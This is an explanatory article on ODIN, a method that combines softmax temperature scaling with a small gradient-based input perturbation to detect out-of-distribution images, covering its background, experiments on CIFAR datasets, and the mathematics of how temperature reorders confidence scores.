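# ODIN: temperature scaling and input perturbation for out-of-distribution detection

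## Classifier confidence as a sign of unfamiliar input, before 2017

ODIN ("Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks") is a method for detecting images that are unlike a classifier's training data. Liang, Li and Srikant introduced it in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). It works on an existing network without retraining. It rescales the network's outputs by a number called the temperature, makes a very small change to the image, and measures the network's confidence. ODIN treats low confidence as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. None of these techniques was new in 2017.

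An ordinary image classifier has a fixed list of classes. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten, including dogs, frogs, trucks and airplanes. A network trained on CIFAR-10 has one output for each class and none for "something else", so it will assign even a chest X-ray or television static to one of the ten. Several works, including *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, call this closed-set recognition.

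That is harmless as long as every input belongs to one of the ten classes, but nobody can guarantee this outside the laboratory. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give the example of a medical diagnosis model that classifies difficult cases with high confidence when it should flag them for a doctor.

An in-distribution, or familiar, input comes from the same distribution as the training data. An out-of-distribution input, or outlier, comes from a different one. Liang and colleagues object to adding an extra class and training it on outliers, because the possible outliers are endless, so retraining would take a lot of computation and might require a much larger network. Detecting outliers from the outputs that the network already produces would take far less computation.

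### Logits, softmax and the threshold

For each class the network computes a raw number, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of the K classes into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose a network with three classes is given an image and produces logits of 4 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "truck". The exponentials of these logits are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The largest probability, 0.84, is the softmax score. A detector based on this score accepts an input as familiar if its score is above a chosen threshold and rejects it as an outlier otherwise. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector would accept this image.

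The score depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of −6, −8 and −9 give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1, so an input that matches every class badly can still get a high score if it matches one class a little less badly than the rest. The score is also sensitive to small changes in the logits because the exponential grows fast. Raising the "dog" logit from 4 to 6 increases the score from 0.84 to 0.98. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute much of the overconfidence of neural networks to this fast growth.

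### The baseline, and how to measure it

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed detecting unfamiliar inputs by applying a threshold to the softmax score. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing how to evaluate detectors for deep networks. Others had already tried thresholds on softmax probabilities. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reports that a threshold helped "somewhat" with unknown objects but did not deal with fooling images, which are meaningless patterns that a network classifies with confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a systematic test across many kinds of data, with measures that later authors could reuse.

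Accuracy is a poor measure for a detector. If 99 inputs in 100 are familiar, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate but detects no outliers. The measures in common use avoid this problem. They can be defined using an example with 100 familiar inputs and 100 outliers, each given a softmax score.

Suppose the threshold is set so that 95 of the 100 familiar inputs score above it, and 40 of the 100 outliers do too. The detector has wrongly accepted 40% of the outliers. This is its FPR95, the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. (Familiar inputs count as "positive" here, so a false positive is an accepted outlier.) The detector has correctly rejected the other 60%, which is its TNR95, the true negative rate at the same threshold. The two rates always add up to 100%, so a lower FPR95 means a higher TNR95, and both are better. A detector that assigned scores at random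 would have an FPR95 of about 95%.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) can be calculated without choosing a threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one familiar input and one outlier in which the familiar input has the higher score. If that happens in 9,000 of 10,000 pairs, the AUROC is 90%. Random scores give 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

### What the baseline achieved

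Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the baseline on images, text and speech. For images, they trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits), and used scenes, letters and random noise as outliers. Their text experiments included a classifier of film reviews, tested on reviews of other products, and a classifier of newsgroup posts, tested on posts about subjects left out of its training. For speech, they trained a recogniser of English speech sounds and tested it on Chinese speech and on English speech with train or restaurant noise in the background.

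| Familiar data | Outliers | AUROC (%) | Mean softmax score of outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 95 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 91 | 56 |
| MNIST digits | Typeface characters | 85 | 92 |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95 | 62 |
| 15 newsgroup subjects | 5 other subjects | 75 | 65 |
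| Newspaper text | Weblog text | 61 | 93 |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85 | 64 |

Every AUROC is above 50% by a statistically significant margin. The weakest result is for weblogs, in a task where a network labels each word's part of speech. According to the paper, these outliers are unusually close to the training data.

In the Gaussian noise row, the digit classifier gave an average score of 91% to images that were unlike anything in its training data and that no person would take for digits. That is far too high as a probability of being right. The AUROC is still 90% because detection depends only on the order of the scores, and genuine digits mostly score above 91%, so the noise tends to rank below them. The baseline beats chance because outliers usually score slightly lower than genuine inputs, even though the scores are far too high nearly everywhere.

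Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had reported a similar noise result for a different kind of digit classifier in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They fed it 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise and counted an error whenever any class received a probability above one half. The error rate was 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8% on the errors. They argued that networks built from roughly linear parts extrapolate. If a logit rises in some direction, it keeps rising, so predictions become more extreme as inputs move away from the training data. As support, they reported that another type of network, whose units respond only near particular points, made no errors on the same noise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, later gave the argument stronger theoretical support for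 networks with ReLU units, the piecewise linear units that most image classifiers used at the time.

The baseline often retains some ability to detect distant inputs, although high-confidence extrapolation alone should make it fail outright. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) suggests that outliers do fall into regions of high-confidence extrapolation in low dimensions, but that implicit biases in deeper networks trained on harder tasks make the outputs more uncertain on data from outside the training distribution. If so, the baseline's success depends on a helpful tendency of trained networks and is not guaranteed.

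AUROC makes the baseline look more useful than it was in practice. When Liang and colleagues ran it on a DenseNet (a then-current type of image network) trained on CIFAR-10, AUROCs against photographs from other collections were around 95%. But the FPR95 was between 34% and 41%, so a threshold that kept 95% of the familiar images would have let in more than a third of the outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the FPR95 on photographs rose to between 68% and 85%.

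On another network, a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the baseline had an AUROC of 84.3% against Gaussian noise but an FPR95 of 99.2%, which is worse than the 95% that random scores would give. The two figures can occur together if nearly all the noise images score below most of the familiar images but above the least confident 5% of them. A threshold low enough to keep 95% of the familiar images then keeps almost all the noise as well.

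Hendrycks and Gimpel also built an abnormality module to improve on their baseline. This extra component judges an input partly by how well the network can reconstruct it. On one set of speech tests, it raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97%. But the module needs to be trained, with artificially corrupted examples standing in for outliers. That left room for a method that improved on the baseline without extra training.

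### Temperature

The first of ODIN's two borrowed tools is a small change to softmax. Divide every logit by a positive number T, the temperature, before taking exponentials:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

At T = 1 this is the ordinary formula. In the example above, with logits 4, 2 and 1, a temperature of 2 lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.63, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.98. As T grows, the probability of every class approaches 1/K. The order of the classes never changes, so "dog" has the highest probability at any temperature.

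The name "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system is in each of its possible states. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea's use in statistics to 1958, when David Cox used it to test whether a two-class predictor's probabilities were too close to 50% or too far from it. They credit its popularity in machine learning largely to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*.

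Hinton and colleagues used a process they called distillation to transfer what a large network had learned to a small one. They argued that much of the useful information lies in the tiny probabilities the large network gives to wrong answers. For example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but much less likely to be mistaken for a carrot. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities are too close to zero to have much influence on training. A higher temperature enlarges them. The small network learns to match the large network's softened probabilities at the same high temperature, then runs at a temperature of 1 after training. On the MNIST test set, a small network made 146 errors after normal training and 74 after training to match a large network at a temperature of 20. The large network made 67. In their speech experiments, they tried temperatures from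 1 to 10.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used temperature to calibrate classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are correct. They found that modern networks were badly overconfident. To correct this, they kept a trained network's weights fixed and chose the single temperature T that gave the best probabilities on a held-out set of labelled data. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5% to 1.3%. The method took a fraction of a second and, on the image datasets, generally matched or outperformed more elaborate alternatives.

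Calibration requires mild temperatures. That 110-layer network was right about 72% of the time, so its average confidence had to be close to 72%. At a temperature of 1,000, the value later chosen for ODIN, a network with 100 classes and logits of ordinary size gives every image a score close to 1%, which is useless as an estimate of accuracy. Guo and colleagues also assumed that test data came from the same distribution as the training data, and their results don't show that a calibrated network is good at detecting outliers.

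### The fast gradient sign method

The second borrowed tool began as a way of making networks fail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly, often invisibly, so that a network misclassifies it. Goodfellow and colleagues found a quick recipe for producing one. Let x be the image and let J be the cost used in training, which for an ordinary classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The altered image is

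x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how the cost changes as each input value rises. Standard software computes it in one backward pass through the network. The method uses only the sign of each entry, moving every input value by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the cost, which lowers the probability of the correct class.

An invisible change can have a large effect because small shifts add up over many input values. A linear unit multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, and every input value shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output changes by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so with weights of average size 0.1 and a shift of 0.01, the output changes by about 3. That is more than enough to change which logit is largest in the earlier example. Random noise of the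 same size would have very little effect, since its contributions mostly cancel.

With ε = 0.1, the method raised one network's error rate to 87% on CIFAR-10 images that had first gone through a standard rescaling. The network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

The method can also raise the score. In an appendix, Goodfellow and colleagues started from random noise and took a small gradient step that increased the probability of a chosen CIFAR-10 class. When the chosen class was frog or truck, the network classified the altered noise as that class every time after a single step. Airplane was the hardest class, with a success rate of about a quarter.

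## The ODIN procedure and its first results, 2017–2018

ODIN perturbs every image in the opposite direction to the fast gradient sign method, to raise the score of the class the network already predicts. It then measures the network's confidence at a high softmax temperature. ODIN leaves the trained network unchanged, but it needs the network's logits and gradients, so it cannot run on a classifier that returns only a label.

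Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant posted their paper in June 2017 and presented it in 2018 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference. Liang and Srikant worked at the University of Illinois. Li did her part of the work at Cornell and then joined Facebook Research. Liang (2017) released the code and four trained networks under the paper's original title, *Principled Detection of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

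### The procedure

ODIN has three settings: the temperature T, the perturbation magnitude ε and the threshold δ. They stay the same for every image. Given an image x, the detector works as follows:

1. Run x through the network, divide the logits by T and apply softmax. Call the most probable class ŷ and its probability S_ŷ(x; T).
2. Compute the gradient of log S_ŷ(x; T) with respect to the image.
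3. Raise an input value by ε if its gradient entry is positive, and lower it by ε if the entry is negative. Call the altered image x̃.
4. Run x̃ through the network, divide the logits by T again and take the largest softmax probability, S(x̃; T).
5. Accept x as familiar if S(x̃; T) is above δ. Otherwise reject it as an outlier.

Liang and colleagues write the third step as

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log S_ŷ(x; T))

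The two minus signs cancel because reversing the sign of every gradient entry reverses the step. So the formula is the same as x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S_ŷ(x; T)), and the step raises the score.

In the longer form, −log S_ŷ is the ordinary training loss at temperature T, with the network's own prediction in place of the correct label. ODIN can therefore compute it without the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples by adding the sign of the loss gradient to the image, whereas ODIN subtracts it.

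The changes to the input are tiny. Most of the experiments with the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 used T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0014. If input values run from 0 to 1, 0.0014 is about a third of one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

An example with invented numbers shows how the steps work together. Suppose a photograph of a dog and an outlier both produce the logits used earlier: 4 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "truck". Both score 0.84 at a temperature of 1 and 0.33389 at 1,000, so no threshold can separate them. Suppose the small step then changes the dog's logits to 4.6, 1.9 and 0.8, but the outlier's only to 4.1, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1,000, the dog now scores 0.33406 and the outlier 0.33391. Both scores are still close to one third, but a threshold of 0.334 now accepts the dog and rejects the outlier.

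The baseline needs one forward pass per image. ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass, because the direction of the step depends on the first output. A backward pass that computes only the gradient with respect to the image takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so ODIN needs roughly three times as much computation as the baseline. It also needs more memory to hold the intermediate results of the first pass until the backward pass uses them.

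Liang and colleagues classify an accepted image using the original x rather than the altered x̃, so ODIN doesn't change the network's predictions on familiar images. This doesn't require a third forward pass, because the first has already produced the label, which is the same at any temperature.

The detector still rejects 5% of familiar images at the usual threshold. These tend to be images that the network is more likely to misclassify. In one test on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues set the threshold to accept 80% of the familiar images. The DenseNet correctly classified up to 98.5% of the accepted images, but only about 82% of the rejected ones. Rejection therefore prevents some mistakes, but it also discards many images that the network would have labelled correctly.

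### The main experiments

Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on two network designs that were among the best image classifiers of the time. One was a 100-layer DenseNet, in which each layer passes its output to all the later layers in the same block. The other was a 28-layer Wide ResNet, which has fewer but much wider layers. They trained each design separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 50,000 training images each time, and kept 10,000 test images as the familiar data. The DenseNet misclassified 4.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 22.4% of the CIFAR-100 ones. The Wide ResNet had slightly lower error rates of 3.7% and 19.9%.

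The outliers came from three collections of photographs. TinyImageNet has 200 classes from the larger ImageNet collection, LSUN has ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and kitchens, and iSUN consists of natural scenes. CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels, so the outliers had to be that size too. TinyImageNet and LSUN each provided two sets of 10,000 outliers, one made by cutting a random patch out of each picture and the other by shrinking the whole picture. All 8,925 iSUN pictures were shrunk.

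They also made two sets of 10,000 noise images. In the uniform noise, each colour value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In the Gaussian noise, the values come from a bell curve with mean 0.5 and variance 1, then values below 0 are set to 0 and values above 1 are set to 1. About 62% of the values are therefore exactly 0 or 1, which gives these images more contrast than the uniform ones.

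They chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each outlier dataset and tested on the rest. Tuning on outlier images later drew objections. The table gives the FPR95 in per cent, first for the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel and then for ODIN. All figures come from the 2018 conference version of the paper.

| Outliers | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
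|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 → 4.3 | 67.8 → 17.3 | 38.9 → 23.4 | 66.6 → 43.9 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.8 → 7.5 | 82.2 → 44.3 | 45.6 → 25.5 | 79.2 → 55.9 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 → 8.7 | 69.4 → 17.6 | 35.0 → 21.8 | 74.0 → 39.6 |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6 → 3.8 | 83.3 → 44.0 | 35.0 → 17.6 | 82.2 → 56.5 |
| iSUN, resized | 37.2 → 6.3 | 84.8 → 49.5 | 40.6 → 21.3 | 82.7 → 57.3 |
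| Uniform noise | 23.5 → 0.0 | 88.3 → 0.5 | 1.6 → 0.0 | 98.2 → 0.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.3 → 0.0 | 95.4 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 99.2 → 1.0 |

The fall from 34.7% to 4.3% appears in the paper's abstract. Out of 1,000 cropped TinyImageNet pictures, the baseline would accept 347 and ODIN 43. The improvement was large by the standards of 2018, when the simple baseline was the only other detector compared in the paper. The result is also close to ODIN's best on photographs. With the same kind of network trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN cut the FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet from 82.2% to 44.3%, a bigger drop in percentage points, but it still accepted more than two in five outliers.

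ODIN helped the Wide ResNet much less than the DenseNet. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it lowered the Wide ResNet's FPR95 on cropped TinyImageNet from 38.9% to 23.4%. The two networks had similar baseline scores on photographs, and the Wide ResNet was the more accurate classifier, but with ODIN, the DenseNet was the better detector on every set of photographs.

The Wide ResNet's AUROC on those cropped pictures rose only from 92.9% to 94.2%, despite the large fall in FPR95. This suggests that ODIN moved many outliers from just above the 95% threshold to below it, but changed the order of the scores much less elsewhere.

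ODIN improved the FPR95 and the AUROC for every network and every pair of datasets. Liang and colleagues write that performance improved in all these cases, but another of their measures sometimes got slightly worse. This was the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of accepted inputs that really are familiar. For the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the area fell from 89.7% to 89.0% on resized TinyImageNet and from 91.7% to 91.2% on iSUN. It is sensitive to the outliers with the highest scores, so ODIN may have moved a few of those further up the ranking.

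The gains on noise look the largest but are the least reliable. For the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, FPR95 on Gaussian noise fell from 99.2% to 1.0%. In a later revision of the paper, Liang and colleagues chose ε using only iSUN and kept T at 1,000. The 4.3% in the abstract did not change, but the DenseNet's 44.3% on resized TinyImageNet rose to 57.0%. The FPR95 of the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 rose from almost zero to 100% on both kinds of noise.

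New settings cannot fully explain the change in the noise results, because the baseline has no ε or temperature to tune and its FPR95 on noise also rose to 100%. One of the revised entries for uniform noise must also be wrong, because the revision reports an FPR95 of 100% with an AUROC of 99.5%. An FPR95 of 100% means that every outlier scores above the lowest 5% of familiar images, so the AUROC can be at most 95%.

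### Statistical distance and ease of detection

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, cropped pictures were much easier to detect than resized ones. Liang and colleagues suggest this is because the crops are less like CIFAR-100. A crop shows only part of a scene, perhaps a patch of wall or sky, while a resized picture keeps the photograph's overall layout, as CIFAR images do.

To test this, they measured the distance between collections using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The calculation starts with a measure of similarity between two images x and x′:

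k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two images, treated as long lists of numbers. The similarity is 1 for identical images and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls, and Liang and colleagues chose it from the typical distance between images in the two collections together. For collections V and W, the squared MMD is then essentially

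(average k within V) + (average k within W) − 2 × (average k between V and W)

If V and W come from the same distribution, images in V are on average as similar to images in W as to each other, and the result is close to zero. If the collections differ, images are on average more similar to others in their own collection than to images in the other one, and the result is larger.

| Outliers | MMD from CIFAR-100 | FPR95 with ODIN, DenseNet (%) |
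|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 0.43 | 17.6 |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.41 | 17.3 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.12 | 44.0 |
| iSUN, resized | 0.11 | 49.5 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 0.088 | 44.3 |

The cropped collections are roughly four times as far from CIFAR-100 as the resized ones, and ODIN accepts far fewer of the cropped images. Liang and colleagues also computed the energy distance, which compares the average distance between images from different collections with the average distances within each collection. The difference is just as clear on this measure, at about 2.3 for the cropped collections and about 0.6 for the resized ones.

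They conclude that detection gets harder as outliers become more similar to the in-distribution data. That is plausible, but five datasets in two clusters are weak evidence for a general relationship. The pattern doesn't hold within the resized group, where TinyImageNet is the closest to CIFAR-100 but iSUN is the hardest to detect.

The pattern also disappears when CIFAR-10 is the familiar data. For the DenseNet, the FPR95 with ODIN was 4.3% and 8.7% on the crops, and between 3.8% and 7.5% on the resized pictures. The paper gives no distances from CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same kind of small photographs, so the crops are probably much further from CIFAR-10 too.

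Another limitation is that MMD, as used here, compares pixels rather than what the images show. Two photographs of the same dog on different backgrounds can therefore be farther apart than photographs of a dog and a fox on the same lawn.

### When the outliers resemble the training images

Liang and colleagues also tried outliers that differed from the training images only in the objects they showed. They randomly split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 80 for training (CIFAR-80) and 20 to use as outliers (CIFAR-20). The MMD between the two groups was 0.057, the smallest of any pair they measured.

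ODIN made almost no difference in this test. It lowered the FPR95 from 84.1% to 81.1%; random scores would have given about 95%. The high temperature that worked so well against scenes and crops did not help here, and the best settings were nearly the same as not using ODIN. For every network Liang and colleagues tried on this task, the best temperature was 1, the ordinary value, and the best ε was 0.0002 or less.

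Liang and colleagues compared a DenseNet's outputs for an image of an apple, one of the 80 training classes, with its outputs for an image of a red pepper, which was not in the training classes. The outputs were very similar, and in both cases the second and third largest logits were close to the largest, possibly because a red pepper shares features with several training classes. ODIN uses only the network's outputs and their gradients, so it has little chance of separating images that produce nearly the same outputs.

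They also tested a DenseNet trained on each CIFAR dataset against images from the other. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, ODIN lowered the FPR95 only slightly, from 81.8% to 81.4%. With the datasets swapped, the FPR95 fell from 57.1% to 47.2%, a useful gain, but the detector still accepted nearly half of the outliers, and the AUROC rose only from 89.0% to 89.8%.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 network may do better because it is more accurate, at about 95% against 77% for the CIFAR-100 network. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, since the Wide ResNet was more accurate than the DenseNet in the main experiments but gained less from ODIN. The number of classes may matter too. A network trained on 100 classes has more classes that an unfamiliar object could resemble, and many CIFAR-100 classes are similar to the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10.

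## Why a high temperature changes which inputs look familiar

Temperature never changes the class a network predicts, but it can change which of two images gets the higher softmax score. As *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) points out, temperature scaling preserves the order of probabilities only within a single input. ODIN's temperature of 1,000 helps only if it makes familiar images score above outliers more often than they do without scaling.

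### How two scores can cross

Let Δᵢ be the gap between an image's largest logit and its logit for class i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest exponential gives the score as

S = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−Δᵢ/T))

The sum runs over the K − 1 classes that the network did not predict. Each adds between 0 and 1, close to 0 if its logit is far below the largest and 1 if the two are tied. A smaller sum gives a higher score.

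Raising T lowers the score of any single image. Mattei and Loureiro review a stronger result: a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, as measured by entropy or any of a broad family of other measures. If one logit is larger than all the others, the score falls from 1 when T is near zero towards 1/K when T is very high. But these results apply to one image at a time. The scores of two images can fall at different speeds, so their order can change as T rises.

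Suppose a network with four classes produces logits of 10, 8, 0 and 0 for a familiar image, and 8, 4, 4 and 4 for an outlier. The familiar image could be a dog that looks somewhat like a cat and nothing like a car or a truck.

| Temperature | Familiar image | Outlier | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.999 | Outlier |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.948 | Outlier |
| 2 | 0.724 | 0.711 | Familiar image |
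| 10 | 0.391 | 0.332 | Familiar image |
| 1,000 | 0.2514 | 0.2508 | Familiar image |

At a temperature of 1, the familiar image scores lower than the outlier because of "cat". That class has a gap of only 2 and adds 0.135 to the sum. The two classes with a gap of 10 add less than 0.0001 together, so widening their gaps would barely change the score. At a temperature of 10, "cat" adds 0.82 and the two distant classes add 0.37 each, while each of the outlier's three other classes adds 0.67. The large gaps now reduce the familiar image's sum enough to give it the higher score. The order of the two scores switches at a temperature of about 1.87.

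### The high-temperature limit

When T is much larger than the gaps, each exponential is close to the start of its Taylor series:

exp(−Δᵢ/T) ≈ 1 − Δᵢ/T + Δᵢ²/(2T²)

Liang and colleagues use this expansion to explain ODIN's temperature. They define U1 as the average of the K − 1 gaps and U2 as the average of their squares. Adding up the terms gives

S ≈ 1 / (K − (K − 1) · [U1/T − U2/(2T²)])

The score therefore rises with U1 − U2/(2T). A larger average gap (U1) raises the score and a larger average squared gap (U2) lowers it, but the effect of U2 fades as T grows. In the example, U1 is 7.33 for the familiar image and 4 for the outlier, while U2 is 68 and 16. At a temperature of 1,000, U1 − U2/(2T) is 7.30 for the familiar image and 3.99 for the outlier, so their order depends almost entirely on U1.

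U2 equals U1² plus the variance of the gaps, so if two images have the same U1, the one with the larger U2 has logits spread more unevenly among the classes it was not assigned to. Softmax gives that image the lower score. If the other image's gaps are all equal, this holds at every temperature. The reason is that exp(−Δ/T) is convex, so for a given average gap, the sum of these terms is smallest when the gaps are equal. A high temperature shrinks the penalty for uneven gaps but never reverses it.

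The approximation itself is no guide to scores at ordinary temperatures. For the familiar image at T = 1 it gives 0.012 instead of 0.881. The limit doesn't depend on it, though. Rearranging the exact formula gives

T(K − 1/S) = Σ T(1 − exp(−Δᵢ/T))

As T grows, each term on the right approaches Δᵢ, so the whole sum approaches (K − 1) · U1. Ranking images by the left side always gives the same order as ranking them by S. So if two images have different values of U1, there is some temperature above which the one with the larger U1 has the higher score.

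U1 also equals K/(K − 1) times the difference between the largest logit and the mean of all the logits. For the familiar image, the largest logit is 10 and the mean is 4.5, so U1 is 4/3 × 5.5, or 7.33. Since K/(K − 1) is the same for every image, a detector at a very high temperature in effect measures how far the largest logit exceeds the mean.

A lemma in Mattei and Loureiro's paper gives the same answer in a different way. They differentiate the logarithm of the softmax denominator with respect to the inverse temperature β = 1/T. This shows that the logarithm of the score rises with β at a rate equal to the largest logit minus the mean of all the logits, weighted by their softmax probabilities at that temperature. At β = 0 the weights are equal, so the rate is the largest logit minus the ordinary mean. Every image has the same score of 1/K at β = 0, so just above zero the image whose score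 rises fastest has the highest score.

In their Proposition 1, Liang and colleagues apply the limit to a detector with no perturbation and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. As T goes to infinity, the detector's error rate approaches a constant that depends only on how U1 is distributed among familiar images and outliers. With equal numbers of each, the constant is 2.5% (half of the 5% of familiar images wrongly rejected) plus half the FPR95 of a detector that uses U1 directly.

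The proposition explains why raising the temperature stops having an effect. It doesn't guarantee that the constant is lower than the error rate at a temperature of 1, because that depends on the images.

### The low-temperature limit and the case of two classes

At low temperatures, the class with the smallest gap dominates the sum. The quantity −T · ln(1/S − 1) ranks images in the same order as the score, and as T falls towards zero it approaches the smallest gap, which is the difference between the two largest logits. The ranking therefore approaches a ranking by this difference. In the example, the difference is 2 for the familiar image and 4 for the outlier, so the outlier scores higher at low temperatures.

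A temperature of 1 is often close to this end of the range. The quantity above is never larger than the smallest gap, and is at most T · ln(K − 1) below it. With ten classes and T = 1, that is about 2.2. So if the gap between the top two logits is more than 2.2 larger for one image than for another, the first image gets the higher score whatever the other eight logits are. With 100 classes the limit is 4.6, so the remaining logits have more influence.

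With only two classes, changing the temperature cannot change how the score ranks inputs. Each input has a single gap Δ, so its average gap and smallest gap are the same. The score is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/T)), which rises with Δ at every temperature. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) includes a proof that temperature preserves the order of inputs in the two-class case.

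With three or more classes, changing the temperature can reverse which of two inputs scores higher, though sources disagree about how much this matters. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a work on classifiers that decline to answer when unsure, gives a three-class example in which one input scores 0.576 and another 0.512 at a temperature of 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at a temperature of 3. It still concludes that temperature can help with only a vanishingly small subset of inputs, because two scores are equal only at isolated temperatures.

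Few pairs of images are exactly tied at any one temperature, but raising the temperature from 1 to 1,000 can still reorder many pairs, because it passes every temperature in between at which two images swap places. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) measured how well softmax confidence separated a classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes. The higher temperature made the ranking worse in this case, with the AUROC, averaged over ten training runs, falling from 0.841 at a temperature of 1 to 0.789 at about 15. AUROC is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect prediction in which the correct one has the higher score, so at least 5% of those pairs must have changed order.

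### Evidence that familiar images have larger gaps

The two limits follow from the softmax formula, but only experiments can show whether the high-temperature ranking is better for detection. Liang and colleagues answer this question with two observations about a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10.

The ODIN paper reports that U1 tends to be larger for familiar images than for outliers, and that among images with similar U1, the familiar ones tend to have a larger U2. The paper's explanation is that some classes in the training data resemble each other and others do not. For a photograph of a dog from CIFAR-10, the network's "dog" output was close to its "cat" output and far above those for vehicles. For a cropped TinyImageNet picture, one output was large and the rest were close together. The invented example has the same pattern.

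These observations explain why a high temperature could help. U1 raises the score of familiar images, but at ordinary temperatures their uneven logits lower it. Raising T removes most of that disadvantage.

Later measurements support the observation about U1. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports average logits for a ResNet-50, another common type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10. Its lead author, Jiachen Liang, is not the Shiyu Liang who introduced ODIN. The average U1 in the last column is the difference between the paper's two averages.

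| Images | Average largest logit | Average of the other logits | Average U1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 9.02 | −0.12 | 9.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.69 | 0.40 | 7.29 |
| TinyImageNet | 7.19 | 0.57 | 6.62 |
| Textures | 5.54 | 0.85 | 4.69 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 5.51 | 0.84 | 4.67 |

Most of the difference comes from the largest logit, and the other logits add a little. The average gap is also closest to the familiar value for CIFAR-100, whose photographs are of the same kind as CIFAR-10's. Two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, show the same pattern. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the average gap in one version was 13.5 for ImageNet and 8.6 to 9.8 for three outlier collections. In the other version, it was 14.6 for ImageNet and 9.0 to 10.7 for the outliers. However, FPR95 depends on how much the gaps for individual familiar and outlier images overlap,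 which averages don't show.

ODIN's main results combine temperature with perturbation, but the appendix lists a few settings that use temperature alone. For cropped LSUN pictures and networks trained on CIFAR-10, tuning gave T = 1,000 and ε = 0. Temperature alone therefore lowered the DenseNet's FPR95 on those pictures from 39.3% to 8.7%. Since 1,000 is close to the limit, U1's FPR95 is also roughly 8.7%.

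Temperature alone also produced the smaller fall for the 28-layer Wide ResNet on the same pictures, and a fall from 34.6% to 23.0% for a narrower 40-layer one. These cases may be unusually favourable to temperature scaling, because perturbation gave no further improvement in them. On MNIST, where Liang and colleagues again used T = 1,000 without perturbation, there was less room for improvement, and the FPR95 on typeface characters fell from 10.3% to 8.7%.

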